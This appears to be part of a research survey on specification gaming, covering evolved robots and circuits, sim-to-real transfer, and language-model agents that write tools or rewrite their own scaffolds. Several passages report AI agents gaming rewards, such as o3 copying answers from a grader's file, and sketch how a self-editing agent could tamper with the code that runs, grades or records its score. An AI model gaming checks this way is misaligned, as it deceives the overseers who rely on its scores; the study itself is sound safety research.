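
### Why searches miss good bodies

A search over a vast set of possible bodies often settles early on a mediocre one and then improves only its controller. Researchers call this *premature convergence*. In *Investigating Premature Convergence in Co-optimization of Morphology and Control*, Mertan and Cheney (2024) compared two ways of evolving soft robots in a two-dimensional world. In one, the body evolved together with a neural network that controlled it. In the other, only the body evolved, and its active cells alternated between expanding and contracting.

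The crude controller had no sensors and nothing to learn, yet it performed best in all four combinations of terrain and maximum body size. Mertan and Cheney expected that the neural networks could produce the same simple rhythm. They conclude that good bodies existed and were easy to find, but the joint search missed them.

The reason is that a controller gets used to its body. Let $P^*(d)$ be the best score that body $d$ could earn with any controller. When a mutation changes $d$ into $d'$, the new creature inherits the old controller $\pi$, which may suit it badly. The search will reject a better body whenever

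$$P(d', \pi) < P(d, \pi) \le P^*(d) < P^*(d').$$

The new body has more potential, but it scores less on the day it appears.

In *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential*, Mertan and Cheney (2025) trained a controller for each of the 1,305,840 viable bodies that fit in a three-by-three grid of cells. They then ran three evolutionary algorithms 100 times each on the same set of bodies. Only 308 bodies counted as near-optimal, even under a generous definition that included the top 30 percent of the range of scores. The three algorithms found a near-optimal body in 17, 22 and 13 of their 100 runs, respectively.

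Depending on the algorithm, 38% to 78% of runs ended with a body that would have been better with one cell changed. The estimates of each body's potential are rough, especially for the best bodies, but a further test supports the explanation. When Mertan and Cheney gave a search these estimates, so that it no longer had to evolve controllers, the search consistently found near-optimal bodies with less computation.

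Premature convergence is a reason to doubt that a search will soon find whatever exploit a larger design space contains. However, the experiments did not test exploits. Toppling requires very little control, so premature convergence could eliminate bodies that do the task as intended while keeping crude exploits.

Joint search can also find a better controller for the same body. Mertan and Cheney took the five best bodies and trained new controllers for them from scratch. For two of the five, they estimated that a new controller had less than a 1 percent chance of matching the jointly evolved one. They suggest that earlier bodies in the lineage served as stepping stones that helped the controller avoid dead ends. So when a joint search outscores a search with a fixed body, the gain may come from better training rather than a better body or an exploit.

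### Language models as robot designers

Some recent systems replace random mutation with proposals from a language model. In *RoboMoRe* (Fang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the model receives a task description and a robot file with the body's measurements blanked out. It fills in new measurements and writes a reward function. Reinforcement learning then trains a controller for each pair of body and reward, and the model receives the results before it proposes refinements.

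A model that writes its own reward could write a generous one. RoboMoRe avoids this by selecting on a separate measure, the distance travelled (or height jumped) divided by the robot's volume. Fang and colleagues divided by volume so that the model would not succeed by making robots bigger. This deals with Sims's towers, but it also creates a strong incentive to make robots smaller.

For the Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the winning RoboMoRe design covered a distance of 135.71, compared with 253.69 for the standard human design. It still scored about 41 times higher because its volume was roughly 77 times smaller. RoboMoRe's design for the Walker, another two-legged robot, also covered less distance than the human design and scored far higher. In the other six tasks, both the score and the distance or height improved.

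Fang and colleagues say openly that efficiency was their goal, so by their own standard the small Half-Cheetah is a success. Anyone who wanted a fast robot would call it a failure. Ha had also rewarded smaller legs in one experiment, but multiplied the score by

$$1 + \log\left(\frac{\text{original leg area}}{\text{new leg area}}\right),$$

which rises slowly. With a natural logarithm, a 77-fold reduction would earn a multiplier of a little over 5, whereas plain division gives 77.

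Some RoboMoRe robots roll along the ground, and others advance by side flips. Fang and colleagues present this variety as a strength, since different bodies suit different ways of moving. But the Ant's task description includes coordinating its four legs, and a distance-based measure doesn't show whether a rolling robot has done that. The paper's concluding discussion covers harder tasks, ways to discard weak designs early and real-world use, but not exploits.

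*LACE-CRAFT* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a language model to propose bodies and rewards together. One instance of the model diagnoses faults, one edits the body, one writes the reward and a fourth combines the proposals. In the main experiments, the model can change the shape of the body's parts but not how they connect. Each search tried 30 new designs, and across five tasks the final robots scored 6 to 92 percent higher than those of an earlier language-model system.

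As in RoboMoRe, the measure that selects robots is separate from the reward that trains them. Wen and colleagues use a fixed measure, the sum of the robot's distances from its starting point at every step. A robot that circled near the start, as the CoastRunners boat circled its lagoon, would score low. The role that diagnoses faults also receives frames from a replay of the current best robot, so it could notice a somersault. But its comments only guide the next proposals, and the score alone determines the winner. Wen and colleagues list misread replays, fragile parts and the gap between simulation and hardware as limitations, but not exploits.

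Their selection rule has a small weakness. The current best robot keeps the score it earned when it won, while each challenger is scored afresh. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this stops the recorded best score from falling but does not guarantee that real performance improves. In their Ant search, the best robot had a stored score of 64,253 and beat a last-round challenger that scored 63,059. When they evaluated the winner again, it averaged 63,397, which would have cut its lead from about 1,200 points to about 340. One search is too little to measure the effect, but retesting the best robot alongside its challengers would remove the advantage of an old lucky score.

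## Does building the design in the physical world remove the exploits?

Building a design physically removes the exploits that depend on errors in a simulator. On a real floor, for example, Cheney's soft robots could not have drifted along by sinking into the ground. But a real pole falls over too, so a physical test would not have stopped Krčah's somersaulting poles. Building the design also exposes it to everything in the room, including things no programmer would have thought to simulate, and a search can use these to raise its score.

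Roboticists call the mismatch between how a design performs in simulation and how it performs when built the *reality gap*. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, sets a practical standard for crossing it. A controller evolved in simulation must do its task reliably on the real robot, but it need not move exactly as it did in the simulator. In the earlier notation, the two tests are

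$$P_{\text{sim}}(d, \pi) = G\big(b_{\text{sim}}(d, \pi)\big), \qquad P_{\text{real}}(d, \pi) = G\big(b_{\text{real}}(d, \pi, w)\big),$$

where $w$ stands for the surroundings. Building the design replaces $b_{\text{sim}}$ with real behaviour, but it leaves the grader $G$ as it was and brings in $w$. Two experiments with evolved electronics show how much $w$ can matter.

### A circuit that used more than its wiring

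In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary search to design a circuit directly on a field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of small logic cells that software can rewire. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a search that used a ten-by-ten corner of the grid. A genome of 1,800 bits determined what each of the 100 cells computed and how it connected to its neighbours.

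The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by giving a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. Engineers would normally use a clock or a timing component, but Thompson provided neither. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the waves the circuit had to tell apart.

The score was the difference between the circuit's average output for the two waves, measured over ten half-second bursts in random order. Small measurement effects gave some credit to useless circuits that just connected the input to the output, and evolution got stuck on them until Thompson added two calibration constants that brought their score down to zero.

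By about generation 4,100, the best circuit did the task perfectly. To find out how, Thompson held cells at constant values and checked whether the behaviour changed. Only 32 cells mattered, and some of those had no connected path to the output. Disabling one of these severely disrupted the circuit. Thompson suggests that they affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling, neither of which appears on a logic diagram.

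Although the circuit depended on such effects, it lost only a little performance when conditions changed. It worked perfectly across the roughly 10°C range in which the population had evolved. When Thompson heated the chip with a light bulb, or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows, the output briefly flicked to the wrong voltage. When he moved the circuit to another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent. Another member of the final population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score in that region, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

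This circuit really told the two waves apart, so it did not game its score. But it is evidence that a search over physical designs will use effects that engineers deliberately ignore, and that reading the diagram may not reveal them. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit could score well only by working on all of them.

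### The evolved radio

Paul Layzell, also at Sussex, built a more flexible device called the evolvable motherboard, a triangular grid of electronic switches into which an experimenter could plug components. A computer could set the switches to connect those components in any combination. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to use the board to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady frequency, with a target of 25 kHz.

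Oscillators usually get their timing from a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. Layzell supplied ten transistors and no capacitors, to see whether evolution could find another source of timing. Transistors connected at random hardly ever oscillate, so a score that rewarded only oscillation gave the search nothing to build on. Layzell therefore rewarded any output at all, even noise, and added a bonus for frequency. With amplitude $a$ and average frequency $f$, the score was

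$$a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\big(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\big),$$

where $k$ is a constant and $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest frequencies measured. The bonus is largest for a perfectly steady signal at 25 kHz. A steady signal at 20 kHz earns 80 percent of it, and a signal whose frequency varies by a factor of two earns at most half.

The equipment took 20 samples of each circuit, 100 microseconds apart, so it measured steadiness over just 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency. Layzell had anticipated one kind of interference, the 50 Hz hum of British mains electricity, so circuits earned the frequency bonus only above 60 Hz.

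Half of the 20 runs produced a real oscillator, within 1 percent of the target. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. An oscilloscope showed that their signals were weak and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The waves stayed steady enough for 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. The circuit board's metal tracks, connected to an open switch with a very high resistance, served as an aerial.

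The exploit arose because the score rewarded amplified noise and the laboratory's computers supplied a signal worth amplifying. A longer sample or switching off the computers would probably have exposed the radios. The exploit also needed design freedom, because an optimiser that could only adjust the voltages on a fixed oscillator could not have wired up an aerial. Bird and Layzell argue that no simulation could practically have produced it. A programmer has to decide in advance which signals can affect a simulated circuit, and nobody simulating an oscillator would include the radio emissions of the computer running the experiment.

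Some of the circuits that did oscillate depended on the laboratory too. Several stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope as a path to ground, so they stopped working when Layzell disconnected it. Swapping the transistors in one typical oscillator for nominally identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30 percent. These circuits really did oscillate on that bench, but an engineer could not have relied on them to do so elsewhere.

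### Minimal simulations

Testing everything on hardware is also slow. Jakobi cites an experiment in which a small wheeled robot called a Khepera took 65 hours, at 39 minutes per generation, to evolve the ability to move around without collisions. Robots break under constant testing, and someone or something has to return them to their starting position. Most researchers therefore still search in simulation and try to make the results work on real hardware.

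*Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* summarises early advice to base the simulator on measurements from the real robot, add noise to the simulated sensors and motors, and calibrate it with physical tests. For *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) built a detailed simulation of the Khepera robot along these lines to test this advice. But a more complicated robot needs a more complicated simulator, which may take longer to build and run than the physical tests it replaces.

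In his 1997 paper, Jakobi proposed *minimal simulations*, in which the designer models only a small set of real interactions that are enough for the task, such as how an infrared sensor responds to a nearby wall. Everything else in the simulator is filler, needed only to complete the virtual world. The simulator changes the filler at random between trials, so a controller that depends on it will do well in some trials and badly in others. The simulator also varies the modelled interactions enough to cover their likely inaccuracies. The search then favours controllers that succeed reliably across trials.

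Reliability has to count for more than the average score. Suppose an honest controller scores 1 in every trial, while another scores 10 when a certain piece of filler helps it and 0 otherwise. If the filler helps in one trial out of five, the exploit averages 2 and beats the honest controller. If each controller instead receives its worst score from ten trials, the exploit wins only when the filler helps in all ten, a chance of about one in ten million.

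Jakobi tested the method on two robots. A Khepera learned a simple memory task, and a camera-carrying robot suspended from a gantry learned to tell a triangle from a square and steer towards the triangle. In both cases, controllers that were reliable in simulation were also very robust in the real world, even though the simulators were built from little more than lookup tables.

The method protects only against differences between the simulator and reality. If the score rewards height, a tall pole will topple in every randomised trial and in the laboratory too. The designer also has to know in advance which interactions matter, which is harder when a search can change the body than it was for Jakobi's robots, whose bodies stayed the same. A search could thin the legs of Ha's Ant to a quarter of their original thickness, so the simulator would need to model how legs break, which it could have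 left out for the original Ant.

### Testing a few designs for real

Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux took a different route in *The Transferability Approach* (2013). They argued that the best controllers in simulation are often the ones that exploit badly modelled physics, so a high score and successful transfer can conflict. Their method makes transfer a second objective. From time to time the search runs a candidate on the real robot and measures the disparity

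$$\Delta(\pi) = \text{distance}\big(b_{\text{sim}}(\pi),\, b_{\text{real}}(\pi)\big).$$

A statistical model learns from these few tests to predict $\Delta$ for candidates that have run only in simulation. The search looks for controllers with a high simulated score and a low predicted disparity, and the researchers choose a high-scoring one that is likely to transfer. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux tried this on a wheeled robot that had to navigate and a four-legged robot that had to walk. In both cases they found efficient controllers that transferred well, with only about ten experiments on the physical robot.

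That is a large reduction, but it comes from testing ten controllers on one robot. Testing ten bodies means building ten robots, and a prediction based on a few of them may be wrong for a body unlike those tested. A low disparity also means only that the robot does in reality what it did in simulation. Krčah's poles could easily pass this test, since falling over is easy to simulate accurately.

### The tokamak's coils

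A controller can cross the reality gap and still strain the machine it runs on. This happened on a tokamak in Lausanne, a ring-shaped fusion device whose magnetic fields hold a very hot gas, called a plasma, away from its walls. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to run all 19 of the device's control coils, sending new voltages 10,000 times a second.

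The network learned in a simulator, with randomisation much like Jakobi's. At the start of each episode, the simulator drew new values for properties such as the plasma's electrical resistance, from ranges based on past experiments. The network was not given these values. Entering conditions where the simulator was known to be inaccurate brought a penalty or ended the episode early, so the network learned to avoid them. The finished controller ran on the real machine with no further tuning. In a basic test, the typical error in the position of the plasma's boundary was 0.75 centimetres, against a target of less than 2 centimetres.

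An early controller from the project had also kept the plasma stable, for two seconds. Dharna and colleagues quote a 2023 interview in which Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on the project, recalls that the controller used coils meant for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists feared the controller would eventually break something and asked the team never to use it again. The team removed those coils from the network's action space, the set of actions it could choose from, and retrained it. The new controller held the plasma without the strain.

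In this case, the exploit also worked in the physical test, which exposed no simulator error. The plasma was stable, but the score left out wear on the machine because the experts considered it too obvious to mention. The machine's design was fixed, so the network gained this strategy only from being allowed to use every coil. Engineers had never used those coils to stabilise the plasma, so they had no reason to write a rule against doing so.

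The team could instead have penalized the strain. If $m$ is the strain that an action causes and $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit, the network will still choose the action whenever it gains more than $\lambda m$ in reward. The penalty works only if $m$ is measured correctly and $\lambda$ is high enough. Degrave and colleagues describe a simulator that treats the conductors as electrical circuits, so it would have needed an additional model to calculate mechanical strain. To remove the coils, the team only had to know which ones to remove. By the argument about hackable proxies, removing options can eliminate reversals but never create new ones, though it also rules out any harmless use of the same coils.

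Designers can't remove a dangerous option that the task requires. The tokamak's power supplies sometimes got stuck at zero when a coil's current changed direction, and the controller could not avoid reversing the current. Degrave and colleagues instead penalised currents near zero, and the network learned to raise the voltage and pass through zero quickly. The penalty was easy to write because the simulator already calculated the currents.

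The coils were also easy to remove because there were only 19, and the physicists knew what each was for. Nobody could have removed the aerial from Layzell's list of parts in advance, because evolution made it out of the board's wiring. Degrave and colleagues suggest that future searches might optimise a reactor's sensors, actuators and walls together with its controller. Such a search could produce new coils that strain the machine in new ways, and engineers would then need a limit on the strain itself.

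## What changes when a language-model agent writes its own tools?

Unlike an evolved robot, a language-model agent that writes its own tools can change its design during a task and keep the change for later ones. Each new tool needs to be checked before the agent relies on it, and in many of these systems a language model does that too.

### Tools improvised from boxes and ramps

Agents found unplanned uses for objects before they could write code. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. At each step, the hiders earned a point if no seeker could see any of them and lost a point otherwise. The seekers received the opposite score. The arena contained walls, movable boxes and ramps. An agent could only move, grab an object or lock it in place.

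After about 25 million games, hiders were building shelters out of boxes. Seekers later learned to get in by climbing ramps, and hiders responded by locking the ramps at the edge of the arena. By 380 million games, seekers had learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" the box to the shelter, though Baker and colleagues had expected the contest to end with the locked ramps. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so a seeker could grip the box beneath it and ride it. Hiders then learned to lock every box before building a shelter.

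Box surfing is a borderline case of gaming. The seekers found the hiders, which is what the score was meant to reward, but they did it by moving in a way that is impossible under real physics. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, wrote in a post about the experiment that agents often exploit an environment or physics engine in unintended ways.

These agents had a fixed design. They combined three actions they had from the start with objects already in the arena, so the researchers could list in advance everything the agents could use.

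### From a script to a library

An agent that writes and keeps its own programs has no such fixed list. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, now mainly of historical interest, in which GPT-4 played the building game Minecraft by writing code.

Voyager asks GPT-4 for a suitable next task, such as crafting a stone shovel. GPT-4 writes a function for the task, and Voyager runs it in the game. If the function fails, Voyager adds any error messages to the next prompt, along with messages from the game, such as a note that the player needs two more planks. GPT-4 revises the code. A separate instance of GPT-4 acts as a critic and decides whether the player has completed the task. If the critic approves, Voyager stores the function in a *skill library*, filed under a description of what it does. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager tries a different task.

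For each new task, Voyager looks up the five stored functions that seem most relevant and adds them to the prompt. GPT-4 can then write a new function that calls the old ones. If $d_k$ is the agent's design before task $k$ and $f_k$ is the function it writes for that task, then

$$d_{k+1} = \begin{cases} d_k \cup \{f_k\} & \text{if } f_k \text{ passes its test,} \\ d_k & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

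By the hundredth task, the design depends on up to 99 earlier decisions about what to keep.

Voyager collected 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the agents it was compared with, and its progress tended to level off when the researchers removed the library. The library also helped a different agent, AutoGPT, which failed all 12 trials on four new tasks without Voyager's functions but succeeded in 4 of 12 with them.

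Voyager puts the code of each retrieved function back into the prompt, so the model can reread it. Many later systems put tools behind an interface instead. Alita, an agent from 2025, packages its tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for language models to call outside programs. A model using MCP normally sees a tool's name, description and inputs, but not its code. According to *MCP-Zero* (2025), Alita searches the web for code, copies projects from GitHub, sets up the software they need and runs the resulting programs. *Phronix* (2026) reports that Alita answered 75.15 percent of questions correctly on the first attempt in GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants.

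Most agents do not yet write their own tools. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) notes that most agent frameworks still rely on a fixed set of hand-built tools or a simple conversational scratchpad.

Tool creation could widen the scope for gaming in three ways. The agent may write the test that its own tool has to pass. It may store a shortcut and reuse it where it no longer fits. Its tools may also reach files, services or other agents that its original actions could not reach.

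### When the agent also writes the test

Suppose a tool's output $y$ must pass $n$ checks, $e_1$ to $e_n$, and its score is the share that it passes:

$$\tilde{R}(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,y \text{ passes } e_k\,\big].$$

An agent that writes both the tool and the checks can raise this score by improving $y$ or by choosing easier checks. It can also approve a bad tool by accident. If it misreads a column of dates as month first, its checks will probably contain the same mistake, and the tool will pass.

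Tests catch fewer faulty tools when the tester shares the tool writer's mistakes. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 30 percent of new tools are faulty, and that an independent tester catches 80 percent of the faulty ones and never rejects a sound one. About 8 percent of the tools that pass are then faulty. If half of the faulty tools instead result from a misreading that the tester shares, the tests catch only 40 percent of the faulty tools, and about 20 percent of the tools that pass are faulty.

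*CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of producing skills, which it defines as folders of instructions, scripts and reference material. The comparison used 85 professional tasks, each with hidden tests that decided success. Without skills, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 30.6 percent of the tasks. When it drafted, tested and revised its own skills at least three times before starting, it passed 34.1 percent. With skills written by people, it passed 53.5 percent.

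In Zhang and colleagues' own system, a separate session of the same model writes the tests. It sees the task, the inputs and the outputs, but not the skill's code or the reasoning behind it. The tests stay fixed while the other session revises the skill. Once the skill passes all of them, the system runs the hidden tests and reveals only whether the skill passed. If it failed, the testing session has to write better tests. The pass rate rose to 71.1 percent with this arrangement.

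The system needed an average of 2.4 rounds of hidden tests per task. It stops at the first success, so on average, more than once per task, a skill passed every test the model had written and then failed the hidden ones.

The 71.1 percent is probably inflated, because the system developed each skill on the same task later used to evaluate it and could try the hidden tests up to five times during development. The agents that tested their own skills had no such help, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from having an independent tester.

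None of this shows a model making its tests easy on purpose, and there seems to be no published case of a tool-writing agent that weakened its own test to get a tool accepted. The closest evidence is Africa and Ting's experiment, in which models that graded their own answers for reward gave themselves nearly full marks, but those models wrote no tools.

### Shortcuts that outlive their task

An agent might have to add up the invoices in a file. Every invoice is in euros, so the agent writes a tool that ignores the currency column. The total is correct, and the tool goes into the library under the name "add up invoices". Weeks later, the agent uses it on a file with invoices in both euros and yen, and the total is wrong.

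How narrow a tool is depends partly on the model's instructions. Voyager's prompt told GPT-4 to make each function "generic and reusable". The tool-creation prompt in *Mem²Evolve* (2026) instead puts a correct solution to the current task above "premature generalization". That is often good advice for programmers, but a narrow tool needs a label that makes its limits clear. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, includes the conditions for using a skill in its definition of a skill. *When Not to Imitate* (2026) proposes storing each skill with notes on where it applies, when to avoid it and how to recover if it goes wrong.

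*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case in which an agent reused a tool on a task it did not fit. The agent wrote the tool to find personal information in customer data, using a fixed list of details such as names and phone numbers. When the agent later used it on medical data, the tool left in ages and postal codes, which could be used to identify the patients. The omission did not raise any score, so it was a mistake rather than gaming.

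The same researchers did find gaming when agents stored memories of past cases instead of tools. They had a simulated customer-service agent handle 100 rounds of requests. Between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings, and its behaviour suddenly became much less safe.

In a more controlled test, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases with ready-made histories of actions and ratings. Leading models often chose actions that had earned good ratings, even when these went against the interests of the user or the business. When a user had been shot, one medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. The models never made such choices without the stored histories. Telling them to treat memories only as reference cut the average rate from 71.8 to 51.4 percent.

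A tool could store the same kind of shortcut in code, but there seems to be no published case of an agent reusing such a tool to raise its score.

Shared libraries could spread a tool's flaws, along with its benefits, to agents that didn't write it. Zhang and colleagues gave skills written by Claude Opus 4.6 to six other models, and all six improved by at least 35 percentage points on the same tasks. *MCP-Zero* proposes that agents register the tools they build so that others can use them.

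### Insecure tools

Shao and colleagues also measured how often agents create tools with security flaws. Each of their 25 test cases targeted a different type of vulnerability and consisted of two similar tasks. The first was harmless, such as extracting an archive to a folder, and gave the agent a chance to write a tool. The second carried a hidden risk, such as an archive containing a file path designed to overwrite something outside the folder. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the agent had handled the second task safely.

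Across eight models from 2024 and 2025, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5 percent of cases on average. The 76 percent in the paper's introduction is the figure for the worst model, GPT-4o. The tool was flawed in 34.5 percent of cases. In another 31 percent, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check.

With 25 cases per model, each case counts for four percentage points, so small differences between the models mean little. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest unsafe rate, at 56 percent, but it was also the judge. The main experiment had no control group of agents that wrote new code for the second task, so it does not show that storing and reusing tools made the agents less safe.

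A second experiment measured how often agents notice malicious code in outside projects and refuse to use it. Shao and colleagues hid such code in copies of eight popular GitHub projects, which gave them 371 samples, and asked agents to turn each one into a tool. The best of six models, Qwen3-235B, refused 27 samples (7.28 percent). GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each refused one.

Most of these failures seem to have happened because the agents didn't check whether the projects were safe. When the researchers told them to assess each project's safety first, Qwen3-235B's refusal rate was 69.0 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 2.7 to 68.5 percent. A full test of this instruction would also count how often it makes a model refuse harmless projects.

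Both experiments are about accidents, whereas in gaming the flaw itself helps to raise the score. A tool that omits a security check does not score higher for omitting it, and an agent that installs a stranger's malicious code gains nothing from the malicious part. Accidents and gaming can still have a common cause, because an agent has no reason to spend effort on security if the score ignores it. If the agent also earned points for speed, these accidents could become gaming, because omitting the check would save time and raise the score.

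### Tools that reach further

The hide-and-seek agents could affect the world only by moving, grabbing and locking. Voyager's programs were more varied but still acted through a supplied set of game commands, and calling a command that did not exist only produced an error. Alita can download and run other people's code, so its designers cannot list in advance everything its tools might do.

A tool written by an agent runs with whatever access the surrounding system allows, so writing one does not by itself give the agent new permissions. An agent with a command line can already read any file within that access. However, a tool can combine several permitted steps into a single call, or bring in outside code whose effects the agent hasn't examined. *Skill1* (2026) warns that agents that accumulate skills by themselves may behave in ways that are difficult to predict or audit, but it does not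 report a case.

There is good evidence that agents sometimes gain access to things their designers meant to keep from them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. No study has isolated how much more access agents gain when they can write and keep tools. Agents that can edit their own main code can affect their scores more directly.

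### How often agents game with the tools they are given

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often agents take illegitimate shortcuts when an honest solution is available. The agents all had the same fixed tools (a command line, Python, and the ability to read and write files) and did not create a library of their own. They could write scripts during a task, but the benchmark did not test whether they would store the scripts and reuse them later.

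The tasks covered data processing, searching logs, speeding up code and reconstructing records from several files. A hidden grader checked whether each run's result was correct, and a separate rule-based check searched the agent's logs for exploits, so a run could be marked both correct and dishonest. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls to do honestly. It found one of the grader's files and copied the answers from it in two calls.

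Exploit rates for the 13 models, all from 2024 and 2025, ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero but relied less on reinforcement learning afterwards, had a rate of 0.6 percent. Thaman treats this as strong evidence that reinforcement learning is associated with exploits, though the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

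Exploits became much more common when Thaman linked five or more steps into a chain. The fifth step was the first that agents could not check for themselves, because its tests were hidden. Thaman suggests this made shortcuts more tempting. If so, an agent that can write good tests for its own tools may have less reason to cheat.

Thaman restricted access to files, protected the grading code and verified intermediate steps. These simple protections cut the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent with no significant loss of correct results.

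Thaman also made the tasks harder without changing the available exploits. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, and the exploit rate rose for every model. It rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent for o3 and from zero to 1.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the increase for Sonnet is too small to be significant by itself. Thaman concludes that agents tend to cheat when cheating is simpler than doing the work.

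If this is right, a tool library could raise or lower the rate of gaming. A shortcut that took twenty calls to discover might take one call once the agent has stored it. But a good tool also reduces the number of calls honest work takes, which might remove the reason to look for a shortcut. Running Thaman's tasks with and without a library that persists between tasks could measure the net effect, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

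## How can an agent that rewrites its own scaffold raise its score without improving?

An agent that edits its own scaffold may be able to access the code that scores it, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better agent. These edits usually happen in a *self-improvement loop*, which changes an agent's code, scores the new version and uses the scores to decide which versions to build on.

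### The loop, step by step

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a coding agent from 2025 that rewrites its own scaffold. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a coding benchmark. Their loop started with one simple agent, which had a command line and a file editor, and ran for 80 rounds.

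Each round starts by picking a parent from an archive of earlier versions. If version $i$ solved a share $\alpha_i$ of its tasks and already has $n_i$ working children, its chance of being the parent is proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n_i}.$$

Among versions with no children, one that solves 50 percent of its tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves 20 percent. Once the higher-scoring version has nine children, it has lost nearly all of that advantage. A falsely high score would therefore give a version more descendants than its real performance justifies. The selection rule excludes versions with perfect scores, so a version that faked 100 percent would have no children, but one that faked 99 percent would be twice as likely to become a parent as one that really scored 50 percent.

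Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed, and describes one improvement as a software request. The parent then edits its own code to make the change. For one benchmark, o1 was also given the private tests, which the agent never sees while solving tasks, so an edit could have put answers into the new version's code. The prompt asked for general improvements, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues found no hard-coded answers when they read the logs and code changes.

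After an agent rewrites its scaffold, the new version attempts ten benchmark tasks, and more if it does well. Its score could rise without any improvement if the agent edited the code that runs the new version to raise a time limit or load saved answers, or edited the grader to count failures as successes.

An agent can edit the code that records its score after grading, so the recorded score can be false even when the test was run correctly. For example, a two-line change can overwrite the measured accuracy with 1.0. An edit can also inflate the score without changing any individual result, by leaving out runs that crashed. If a version of the agent solves four of ten tasks and crashes on three others, leaving out the crashes raises its score from 40 to 57 percent.

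Finally, the loop selects which versions to keep. The DGM keeps every version that runs and can still edit code, whatever its score. In one experiment, about half of the new versions failed this test. If an agent could edit this step, it could keep a broken version or discard a better rival. It could also change what the next round receives, such as old logs or notes about what has worked.

The number that guides the loop is therefore the result of several functions:

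$$\hat{s}(d) = R\big(G(E(d))\big),$$

where $E$ runs design $d$ on the tasks, $G$ grades the output and $R$ records the grade. An edit that reaches the code of any of these functions, not just the grader, can raise $\hat{s}$ directly. Wang, Zhang and Shao call these functions execution, evaluation and recording. Their classification of tampering adds selection and propagation, which is the supply of versions, records or memory to later rounds.

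### What four systems let an agent edit

Self-improving systems differ in how much of this loop they open to editing. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS; Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) introduced *Meta Agent Search*, in which a "meta agent" writes other agents. It fills in one function that takes a task and returns an answer, inside a framework of fewer than 100 lines. The loop scores the new agent and adds it to an archive that the meta agent reads before writing the next one. The meta agent never changes, so a bad edit cannot damage the program that writes the edits.

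AFlow searches over workflows, programs that set which model calls an agent makes and in what order. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) places such searches in an earlier generation because they don't change the code that manages each agent's memory, tools and control loop. The DGM can rewrite that code, and the agent that solves the tasks also edits itself.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the code that solves tasks and the code that improves the agent into one program, and lets the agent edit all of it. The opening instruction is just to modify any part of the codebase.

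| System | What an edit can change | What writes the edit | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | The function that turns a task into an answer | A separate meta agent | The meta agent and the evaluation |
| AFlow | The workflow of model calls | A separate optimising model | The search procedure and the code beneath each call |
| DGM | The agent's tools, prompts and workflow | The agent, following o1's request | The archive, parent selection and the step that writes requests |
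| Hyperagents | The task-solving code and the improvement procedure | The agent | The evaluator, the task data and, in most experiments, parent selection |

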